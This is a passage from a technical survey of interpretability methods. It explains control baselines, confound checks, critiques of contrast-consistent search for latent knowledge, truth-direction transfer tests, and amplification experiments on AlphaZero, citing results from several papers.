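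With 500 runs, very small effects become statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045, so even an average of 0.52 would easily pass the significance test. Researchers should therefore report the score as well as the p-value.

A more serious problem is that every run uses the same concept images. Suppose a researcher picks one random set of images and calls it a concept. With difference-of-means vectors, run i gives vᵢ = a − bᵢ, where a is the mean of the concept set and bᵢ is the mean of a fresh random batch, both measured from the overall mean. If the sets are equally large, any two of these vectors have an expected cosine of about 0.5, because they share a. All 500 vectors partly reflect the same accidental features of the concept images, so their scores may not average 0.5, and a meaningless concept can pass the t-test.

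A better test would run the same procedure on many random concept sets and compare the real concept's score with theirs. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) partly does this by testing the concept's score against that of random images instead of 0.5.

TCAV's test measures a concept vector's influence on one output. A vector that separates striped images perfectly may fail the test for "fire engine" because stripes don't affect that classification.

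### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing on held-out data can miss some forms of memorisation. A probe that learns a separate answer for each word will also do well on new sentences that contain the same words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this.

Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

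| Probe | ELMo layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | First | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the largest is nearly as accurate on random tags. This favours concept vectors, which are linear. Even so, the linear probe learned 71 percent of the random tags, far more than it would get by guessing.

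A researcher can adapt the test to concept vectors by randomly labeling each word, sentence template or source as positive or negative and fitting a vector to those labels. Each word, template or source must keep the same label in the held-out data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes control tasks as random labels on inputs, which omits this requirement. If every input had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new inputs, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance.

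### Untrained networks

A network can make a concept easy to read without having learned anything about it. If a layer multiplies its input x by an invertible matrix W, any direction v in the input has a counterpart v′ = (W⁻¹)ᵀv after the layer, because

v′ · Wx = v · x.

The two directions give identical scores, even if W is random. Real layers are more complicated, but the example shows why an untrained network can preserve whatever was already easy to read from the input.

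Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled feature and used it to judge which marked tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. When Heap and colleagues replaced the input embeddings with fresh noise for every token, the scores fell close to chance.

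The features themselves were different. A typical feature in the random models responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the trained model became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are inadequate, but say they aren't claiming that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter notes that single-token features are the easiest to explain and predict, which would raise the scores for random models. Others quote a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. The experiment also produced many single-token features, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adds that such scores depend on the quality of the explanation and the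 judging as well as the quality of the feature.

These replies defend SAEs but also strengthen the case for the control. Without the random models, a researcher could have cited the high scores as evidence that training had produced the features. The control may be easier to pass in other domains. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the data the way word meanings are.

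### Random parts inside a sparse autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. The team froze either the encoder, which sets when each feature is active, or the decoder, which sets the feature's direction, at random values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but only as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These are the results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B:

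| Version | Explained variance | Accuracy using one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they say that the random baselines match trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across all the models, layers and designs in their appendix, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on accuracy and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three training runs per version.

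The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Suppose that r is the random starting direction and f is a true feature direction perpendicular to it. Then

w = 0.8r + 0.6f

has length 1 and meets the limit, but its cosine with f is 0.6. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.02. Training could therefore move w a long way towards a real feature without breaking the rule.

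For reading a concept from activations, the frozen encoder is the closest thing to a set of random directions. It scored 0.64, clearly worse than 0.72 but also clearly better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. The method picks the most useful of 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues note that with so many to choose from, some will correlate with any concept by chance. A researcher who reports the best feature in a large dictionary should therefore also report the best feature in a random dictionary.

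Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits the metrics in SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite, and finds that two failed several checks and the others were noisy when rerun on the same SAE. Small gaps between trained and random SAEs may therefore partly reflect weak benchmarks.

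### Surface features of the input

Researchers can test for surface features by fitting a simple classifier to the inputs without using the activations. For text, the classifier might use only length or word counts. For chess, it could use the piece on each square. A linear classifier given those pieces could recognise every piece concept in the AlphaZero study. High accuracy on those concepts therefore shows that the network's later layers retain the information, but not that AlphaZero had to learn the concepts.

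Comparing overall accuracies isn't enough to tell whether a concept vector carries information beyond word counts. Suppose a word-count classifier orders 160 of 200 held-out pairs correctly and a concept vector orders 170 correctly. If the vector is right on 30 of the 40 pairs that the word counts got wrong, it probably carries additional information, since random guessing would do that well only about once in 900 attempts. But if the vector reaches 170 by getting only 20 of those 40 pairs right and 150 of the other 160, it might just be a slightly different word counter.

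### Removing known concepts

A new vector may also duplicate one that researchers already have. The angle between the two isn't a reliable check. In the utility project, the logistic-regression direction had a low cosine with the directions from all the other methods, even though all the directions were fitted to the same concept.

Instead, the researcher can remove the known concept and test the candidate again. If u is the known vector, scaled to length 1, the new activation is z′ = z − (u · z)u, and the candidate's score becomes

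v · z′ = v · z − (v · u)(u · z).

If the candidate's held-out accuracy falls to the level of a random direction once the known vector is removed, the candidate probably relied on the known concept. If accuracy stays high, the researcher still has to check that the removal eliminated the known concept. Suppose the concept moves activations by (1, 1), but the known vector is (1, 0). Removing that vector leaves a difference of (0, 1), which a candidate could still use to detect the concept perfectly.

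The utility project shows that this happens in practice. After removing a direction, the researchers trained a new classifier to see whether it could still recover the concept. Removing the logistic-regression direction made almost no difference, although it had been the best classifier. Removing the difference of means worked much better. The new classifier's accuracy fell to about 50 percent when it was trained on the same data used to find the direction, but it still did better than chance when trained on separate data. The retest should therefore train the new classifier on separate data, or the removal will look more complete than it is.

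Removing too much is also a risk. Chess concepts such as king safety and attacking chances are related, so removing every known concept that correlates with a candidate could also remove a real new concept.

### Real concepts that are easy to learn

The main objection to several of these controls is that they reject concepts for being easy to detect. For example, a classifier based on word counts would recognise French text almost perfectly, and an untrained network would probably preserve enough information about the words for a vector to do so too. Yet Gurnee and colleagues searched for individual neurons that respond to French, and the classifier's success doesn't show that such neurons can't exist.

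*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but argues that control tasks, which give words random tags, imitate language poorly. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes the task relatively trivial.

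In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Activations that clearly identify each word also make random tags easier to learn.

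Hewitt and Liang's results for the two ELMo layers are ambiguous in the same way. The second layer is slightly worse for reading parts of speech, but its selectivity is higher because accuracy on the random tags falls by 6 points. The second layer may represent grammar more cleanly or just make individual words harder to identify.

One alternative is to measure how complicated the probe has to be. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A simple rule needs fewer bits than a long list of memorised answers, even when the two are equally accurate. The method also doesn't require the tuning that selectivity does.

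The objection is right about easy concepts, but it doesn't apply equally to every control. A French vector that does no better than word counts may still detect French well, but the researcher can no longer claim that it reveals something the network had to learn. An empty, memorised or random vector is useless even as a detector, so researchers should check for those three problems first with any concept vector. Comparisons with untrained networks and surface features become essential when the researcher claims to have discovered what the network learned in training, as in the AlphaZero study.

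## Whether separation identifies the intended concept or a correlate

A vector can order new pairs correctly, put its weight on few units, outperform every trivial direction a researcher tries, and still stand for the wrong property. Suppose that every polite request in a dataset is a question and every blunt one is an order. Each difference vector is then c + q, where c is the shift that politeness produces in the activations and q is the shift that the question form produces. The gap in score is

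v · (c + q) = v · c + v · q,

and the tests measure only the sum. A vector with v · c = 0 and v · q = 1 orders every pair correctly, and so does one with v · c = 1 and v · q = 0. New pairs from the same source contain the same mixture, so held-out data cannot tell the two vectors apart.

Sparsity can favour a correlate over the intended concept. Suppose the question form raises one unit by 2, while politeness raises four other units by 0.5 each. To reach a margin of 1, a vector needs a total weight of 0.5 on the question unit or 2 on the politeness units, so the L1 method returns the question vector. As with length earlier, a comparison with swapped labels would not reveal the confound. A classifier that uses punctuation would reveal it, but a subtler confound, such as how confident the writer sounds, could go unnoticed.

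### Contrast-consistent search

The best-studied case of this problem concerns truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) aimed to find knowledge in a language model even when the model's output is false. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a truth direction without labels.

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and writes each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). One of the two statements is true, but CCS has no labels showing which. The most obvious difference between them is the last word, so Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and do the same for "No". A vector θ and a constant b then turn each adjusted activation z into a probability that the statement is true, p = σ(θ · z + b), where σ maps any number to a value between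 0 and 1.

Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term requires the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to add up to one, so if "Yes" has a 90 percent chance of being right, "No" should have 10 percent. On its own, this term can be satisfied by answering 0.5 to everything, which is useless. The confidence term penalises that solution because it requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

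| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero vector gives the answer 0.5 when b is also zero. The confidence term penalizes this answer, so it serves the same purpose as the margin in the chess method. Among answers that are the same for every statement, 0.4 has the lowest loss, but a confident and consistent answer always has a lower one.

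Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for logistic regression trained with labels. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation was more accurate on the test set. With 400 test questions, an uninformative probe would score about 52 percent under this rule, so the rule explains little of the result.

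Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. This lowered the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. They attribute the method's success to the fact that truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features are likely to satisfy.

### Why other features have the same loss

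Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two terms do not single out truth. Any feature h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether it mentions an animal, gives a loss of zero when p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities are then (1, 0) when h = 1 and (0, 1) when h = 0, which are the last two rows of the table. The final answer, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is h itself. Truth is one of 2ᴺ such features for N questions.

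Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. For any chosen set of answers, they build a new probe by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the original probe disagrees. This only changes the sign of the consistency error, so its square stays the same. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the squared error is 0.01 both times. The confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so they first make a small correction to make it symmetric. The new probe then has exactly the same loss as the original but gives the chosen answers.

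The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. By the counting argument given earlier, a linear probe in a large layer can fit almost any labelling of the training questions, but a held-out test would rule out a labelling that has no pattern. The dangerous features are those that the network also represents on new questions, because a probe for them can pass that test. Whether CCS finds such features has to be settled by experiment.

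### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractors to three of the original datasets. They compared CCS with two simpler unsupervised methods, both applied to the difference vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) classifies by the direction of greatest variance, and k-means sorts points into two clusters. The researchers ran each method with 50 random seeds on three models. The main results are for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

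In the first experiment, half of a set of film-review prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", assigned at random. CCS, PCA and k-means all fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and k-means instead detected the added word, as did a substantial share of the CCS runs, some with 100 percent accuracy.

This can happen even though both members of a pair end with the same added word, because subtraction cancels only effects that are the same in both. The network must have combined the word with the label, so that the difference between "positive" and "negative" pointed one way before "Banana" and another way before "Shed".

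Such words would not appear in a real dataset, so the second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt described Alice as an expert and included her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned version of T5, a single mention of her opinion did not produce this pattern, but repeating it several times did. Farquhar and colleagues note that the direction may represent whether her verdict and the label at the end of the prompt are the same word, rather than what Alice believes.

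The third experiment never stated Alice's view of the text being classified. The examples in the prompt showed her avoiding the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave the answer Alice would give, though the runs did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the correct topic. The number of bad runs doesn't translate directly into an error rate for users, because Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten. But the theorems give no reason to expect that the run with the lowest loss found the truth.

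In a further test without a distractor, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, changed noticeably when the prompt told the model to read each question literally. CCS and PCA also agreed more often than two independent methods with their accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues cite Emmons's earlier calculation that PCA was 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS in the original experiments. The contrast pairs therefore seem to account for most of CCS's effectiveness, with the consistency condition adding little.

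The supervised baseline worked throughout, but Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the training data, which can be high in a large layer whatever the labels are. Its success therefore does not show that labels solve the problem. Labels do rule out a random distractor, but the experiments do not measure how well they do so.

### Replies and later work on truth

One reply is Burns's argument, made soon after the original paper, that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so a better consistency condition would not exclude them. Farquhar and colleagues concede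 that supervision is also difficult, since people cannot label questions whose answers they don't know, and they leave open which problem is harder.

Another approach is to change what the unsupervised method finds most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why this is necessary. Subtracting the two averages removes the most salient difference within the pairs, so CCS works only if the next most salient difference happens to be knowledge.

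Later research mostly used labelled statements, but a classifier trained on them can still learn a correlate of truth instead of truth itself. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a linear classifier at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the classifiers separated held-out statements of this kind almost perfectly. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the classifiers from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

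An AUC of 0 means a vector separates true from false statements perfectly but in reverse, whereas an AUC of 0.5 is chance. These vectors therefore track something, probably whether the city is in the country. True affirmative statements pair a city with its own country and true negated statements pair it with a different one, so a vector for this match ranks the affirmative statements correctly and the negated ones in reverse.

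Poulis and colleagues measured the change across layers by comparing a direction whose meaning reverses under negation with one that tracks truth either way. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10 percent. Each explained about 33 percent at layer 12, and the general direction explained more after that. Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these two directions form a two-dimensional space for truth. Because Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, Poulis and colleagues argue that the 2024 finding describes a transition between layers, not a general property of truth.

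Evidence also suggests that some truth directions are quite general. *The Geometry of Truth* found directions that transferred across topics and sentence structures, and in the 2026 experiments classifiers from middle layers worked on negated statements. But Poulis and colleagues found that the direction appears in later layers for arithmetic, and for counting how many of five cities are in a given country, than for simple facts. It also became less reliable as the number of steps increased. Asking the model to judge correctness changed the direction and could improve transfer between factual tasks. They cite Liu and colleagues, who found in 2024 that classifiers trained on one task transferred poorly but did better when trained on more than 40 varied datasets. The evidence supports a usable truth direction for simple facts in some layers, but gives much weaker support for a single direction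 covering everything a model takes to be true.

### Separating directions and concept-aligned directions

The tilt in a classifier's direction, described earlier, can be large even when no other property goes with the labels. Take a layer with two units and activations

z = t(1, 0) + n(1, 1),

where t is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and n is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, unrelated to t. The concept moves activations along (1, 0). The vector v = (1, −1) gives the score

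v · z = t(1 − 0) + n(1 − 1) = t,

so the noise cancels and v separates perfectly. Scores along (1, 0) itself are t + n. For a random positive and a random negative example, the gap is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the concept's own direction orders only about 56 percent of such pairs correctly.

A researcher who judges by held-out separation would choose (1, −1). Its cosine with the concept direction is 1/√2, or 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Adding it to an activation lowers the second unit, which the concept never changes. If the noise lies only 10 degrees from the concept direction, the vector that cancels the noise is 80 degrees from the concept, with a cosine of 0.17, and still separates perfectly.

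Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, derive the general result. They let the noise lie along (sin α, cos α) with variance 1 and add a small independent noise of variance σ² to each unit. Write the classifier's vector as (1, w). The second weight has no effect on the average gap between the groups, because the concept changes only the first unit. The classifier can therefore choose w to make the scores as stable as possible, and the variance is lowest at

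w = −(sin α cos α) / (σ² + cos² α).

At 45 degrees, w = −0.5 / (σ² + 0.5). When σ is close to zero, w is close to −1, as in the example above. When σ = 1, w is −⅓ and the cosine rises to 0.95. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression favors the lower-variance vector and give a similar argument for support vector machines.

Their remedy is the difference of means, which converges to (1, 0) as the sample grows, but in a small sample the noise may not cancel. With 100 examples per group in the example above, the difference of means has an error along (1, 1) with a standard deviation of about 0.71. An error of one standard deviation in the negative direction gives (0.29, −0.71), whose cosine with the concept is only 0.38. Matched pairs avoid this if both members of each pair have the same noise, because each difference vector is then exactly (1, 0).

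The remedy also fails when the unwanted property n correlates with the labels. Suppose n averages 1 higher in the positive group. The difference of means becomes (2, 1), which includes the confound, while the classifier's direction, (1, −1), still cancels it. The difference of means includes any property whose average differs between the groups, but the classifier can discount one that varies a lot within each group. If the confound takes one value in every positive example and another in every negative one, neither method can identify it.

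Pahde and colleagues compared the difference-of-means vector with the classifier vector in image-recognition networks. In one experiment, they added a timestamp to 1 percent of the melanoma images in a skin-photograph dataset, so that a network could learn to use it as a shortcut. They defined the true direction for each image as the activation with the timestamp minus the activation without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on three datasets, the difference of means aligned better with the true direction, although the classifier vector better separated images with the concept from those without it.

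The alignment result is almost guaranteed, because the true direction is itself a difference between activations. A repair test gives more independent evidence. The team retrained each network with a penalty for using the timestamp direction, then measured accuracy on test images that all had a timestamp.

| Network | No repair | Best classifier direction | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
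| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gain is very large for VGG16 and between 1 and 5 points for the others. In a second dataset, where extra brightness was the shortcut, the difference of means beat the best classifier by 5 points in VGG16 and 4 in ResNet50, matched it in EfficientNet-B0 and was 1 point worse in the Vision Transformer. The difference of means is therefore the better default for changing a network, but its advantage varies by network. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier directions for detecting whether a concept is present.

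### Concepts that overlap in the training data

In real data, researchers rarely know how two concepts are related, so Schut and her co-workers built an artificial dataset called Elements. They controlled the colour, pattern, size and position of the shapes in its images. They trained one network on each of three versions of the dataset and compared the concept vectors for "red" and "triangle".

In the first version, colours and shapes were independent, and the "red" and "triangle" vectors showed no notable correlation. In the second, every red shape was a triangle but triangles could have other colours, and their cosine similarity was mildly positive. In the third, every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red, and the two vectors were about as similar to each other as two "red" vectors from repeated runs.

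The third result is expected, since "red" and "triangle" apply to the same shapes in that version. The second is more worrying, because the data did contain triangles that were not red. For the class "striped triangles", the score for the influence of "red" on the network was also higher in the second version than in the first, although the class does not depend on colour. The higher score may not be entirely an error in the vector. If every red shape is a triangle, redness is good evidence of a triangle, and the network may have used it.

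Schut also found negative cosines between the vectors for different colours. A shape has only one colour, so the vector for "red" partly stands for "not blue" and "not green". A vector can also encode position. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a vector spatially dependent if it scores the concept higher in one part of the image than in another. If the examples have stripes only on the left, the vector labelled "stripes" can stand for "stripes on the left".

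### From standard chess to Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues tested whether concept vectors fitted to standard chess positions also worked on Chess960 positions. The aim was to change the surroundings of each concept while keeping the concept itself. Chess960 has mostly the same rules as ordinary chess, but the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions for the test, 40 for each of six concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre.

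They used the sparse L1 method, logistic regression and a small neural network. The figures below are percent accuracies averaged over the six concepts.

| Method | Fitted and tested on standard chess | Fitted on standard, tested on Chess960 | Fitted and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse concept vector | 82.1 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Logistic regression | 76.5 | 69.3 | 65.3 |
| Small neural network | 62.5 | 55.1 | 59.5 |

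Accuracy fell for every concept and method, which is good evidence that something in the standard positions had helped the vectors. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10 to 20 percent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the drops in their results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only 4 of the 18 exceed 10.

The last column complicates their conclusion. If the Chess960 activations contained the concepts clearly and the original vectors had only captured features of standard openings, fitting new vectors to Chess960 should have recovered the lost accuracy. Instead, average accuracy fell for the two linear methods. The Chess960 set is small, so poor estimates may explain part of this. The network also plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, so it may represent those positions less clearly. The experiment changed both the confounds and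 the network's familiarity with the input, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy. Holding out whole families of standard openings would change the confounds while keeping the positions familiar.

### Crossing the concept with its confounds

A researcher who suspects a particular confound can build pairs in which it varies in the opposite direction from the concept. If the concept is politeness and the suspected confound is length, this requires four kinds of request: polite and long, polite and short, blunt and long, and blunt and short.

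| Comparison | A politeness vector | A length vector |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and long against blunt and short | Correct | Correct |
| Polite and short against blunt and long | Correct | Wrong |
| Polite and long against polite and short | No preference | Prefers the long request |

The researcher should report accuracy for each row. A vector that scores 100 percent on the first row and 60 percent on the second has the same average as one that scores 80 percent on both, but only the first vector clearly depends on length.

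Let c be the shift that politeness produces and s the shift that length produces, and suppose the two simply add. Requiring a margin of 1 in the first two rows gives

v · c + v · s ≥ 1 and v · c − v · s ≥ 1,

which together mean that v · c ≥ 1 + |v · s|. A vector that passes both rows therefore responds more to politeness than to length, but it may still respond to length. Only the third row measures v · s directly, since its two requests are equally polite.

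The experiment with Alice was a crossed design, because the researchers assigned her opinion at random and scored the method against both her opinion and the review. Crossed data let them detect the failure but not correct it, because an unsupervised method has no labels specifying which of the two properties to track. The same limit applies to discovered chess concepts, where a vector may track only how good a position is.

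When labels are available, crossing the concept with a named confound can remove that confound, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten confounds and the concept, with two values each, make 2,048 combinations. Assigning the confounds at random avoids building every combination and makes them independent of the concept on average. Neither design controls for a confound that nobody has listed, and some combinations are hard to produce naturally. For example, an extremely polite request of only two words may be strange enough to introduce a new difference.

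### Testing in new formats

Testing a vector on a new format can reveal confounds that the researcher did not think of. If a vector fitted to short factual statements also works on dialogues, questions and negated sentences, it does not depend on anything specific to the first format. The test is most useful when the new format breaks a likely correlation. Adding "not" to the statements about cities reversed the link between truth and matching names, while translating them into French would probably have kept it.

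When a vector fails in a new format, an AUC near 0 suggests that it follows a correlate whose relation to the concept has reversed. An AUC near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the correlate may be missing, or the network may represent the concept along another direction in that format or not at all. Fitting a new vector in the new format helps distinguish these cases if there is enough data.

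Passing a transfer test does not rule out some correlates of the intended concept. For example, a direction for "what a well-informed person would say" could pass every transfer test for truth that uses well-known facts, whatever the format. To distinguish this direction from one for truth, a researcher needs questions that well-informed people get wrong, and reliable answers to them.

### Scoring other concepts

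The remaining check is to test a vector on data labelled for a different concept. Nicolson and colleagues define a strict form of entanglement, in which the vector scores every positive example of the other concept above every negative one. Real data rarely meet this condition, so the AUC is a more practical measure. A vector for "stripes" should have an AUC of about 0.5 on images labelled for "red", and values well below 0.5 matter as much as values above it.

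With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the AUC of an unrelated vector has a standard error of about 0.06. A researcher who tries 100 concepts unrelated to the vector should therefore expect about five AUCs outside the range from 0.39 to 0.61 by chance. A correlated concept can also raise the AUC. If the blue images contain more skies than the non-blue images, a vector that responds only to skies will have an AUC above 0.5 for "blue". The researcher needs blue and non-blue images with equal numbers of skies before concluding that the vector responds to the colour.

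When a vector responds to the wrong concept, Schut recommends adding examples of that concept to the negative set and fitting the vector again. For instance, to make a "triangle" vector less dependent on red, the researcher would add red squares and circles as negatives. If the new vector detects triangles as well as before but no longer responds to red, the original data were consistent with either concept. If no such vector can be found, Schut concludes that the layer does not separate the two concepts linearly, though too few examples could produce the same result.

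Nicolson and colleagues re-examined concept vectors for a skin-cancer classifier and found that changing the negative examples could substantially change what a vector meant. In the version of Elements where all red shapes are triangles and all triangles are red, the training data lack the negatives needed to distinguish red from triangle. A researcher could draw a red circle, but the network was never trained on one, so the result would also depend on how it handles unfamiliar images, as in the Chess960 test.

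## Whether the model uses a direction that passes

A vector can pass every test described so far and still have no effect on what the model does. Suppose a language model's activations clearly show whether a request is polite, but the model answers polite and blunt requests the same way. A politeness vector would order new pairs correctly, even when length varied in the opposite direction, and would outperform random directions. But changing an activation's politeness score would not change the answer.

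### Encoded or used

On one view, a network has a concept only if changing the concept's representation changes what the network does. Schut gives a theoretical reason for requiring this effect. She argues that a powerful enough decoder can recover almost any concept from a network, even an untrained one.

Her argument combines two known results. First, a two-layer decoder with 2n + d weights can reproduce any function on a sample of n points in d dimensions, so 16,784 weights would be enough to match any labels for 200 activations with 16,384 numbers each. Second, in the form of the lottery ticket hypothesis that Schut uses, switching off the right connections in a large enough random network leaves a smaller network that computes almost any target function. A decoder could then read the concept from this smaller network. Schut concludes that researchers should show that the model uses a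 concept, or at least limit how powerful the decoder can be.

The argument is weaker against concept vectors than against large decoders. The decoder in the first result needs more weights as the sample grows, which allows it to memorise, and a held-out test would expose that. Switching off connections also changes the network, so the smaller network's activations are not the ones a researcher would record from the full network. A single direction that orders unseen pairs correctly has passed a harder test. But an untrained network can still preserve information from its input without using it, as in the invertible layer example.

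The opposing view is that information a model encodes but doesn't use is still a finding. Schut allows an exception for applications where it only matters whether a feature is present. Physicists could use the event-quality features in the neutrino network to discard bad events, even though the network doesn't use those features to estimate an event's direction. A model may also use a feature for some outputs and not others. The model that answers polite and blunt requests in the same way might use its representation of politeness when someone asks it to describe the writer's tone.

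Each view is right about a different claim. Evidence from an intervention is necessary to say that AlphaZero chose a move because of a concept, but not to say that its activations contain the concept.

### Amplification and ablation

Let u be the concept vector scaled to length 1. The simplest form of amplification is

z′ = z + au,

which raises the score along u by exactly a. Ablation uses the formula given earlier for removing a known concept, z′ = z − (u · z)u, and sets the score to zero. Zero may be an unusual value. If ordinary scores range from 8 to 12, the network never produces a zero by itself. A common alternative sets the score to its average, m:

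z′ = z − (u · z − m)u.

Amplification tests whether more of the direction is enough to change the output, and ablation tests whether the output depends on it. The results can differ if, for example, two units both carry the concept and the output equals the larger of them. Amplifying one unit raises the output, but ablating it has no effect because the other unit still carries the concept. Finding no effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores a direction.

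### The AlphaZero amplification experiment

Schut and colleagues used amplification to check whether their vectors captured the intended concepts and influenced AlphaZero's moves. They mixed each vector into the activation with the rule

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v.

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original activation to replace, β sets the relative length of the replacement, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary (L2) length.

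For the 100 puzzles in each of the 14 strategic themes, the team checked whether the network's preferred move, without any search, was on the list of solutions. They report the relative gain (Ã − A)/A, where A is the share solved without amplification and Ã is the share solved with it, so going from 50 solved puzzles to 55 is a 10 percent gain. They ran the test at layers 18, 19 and 23. Amplification could improve performance, and the vectors with the highest held-out accuracy brought the largest gains.

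The team chose β = 0.01 after trying a range of values on two randomly selected themes. At layer 23, the score was 59.42 with this value, stayed above 58 up to β = 0.1, and fell to 40.33 at β = 2. The score was insensitive to β only at small values, though the team describes the results as not very sensitive to it.

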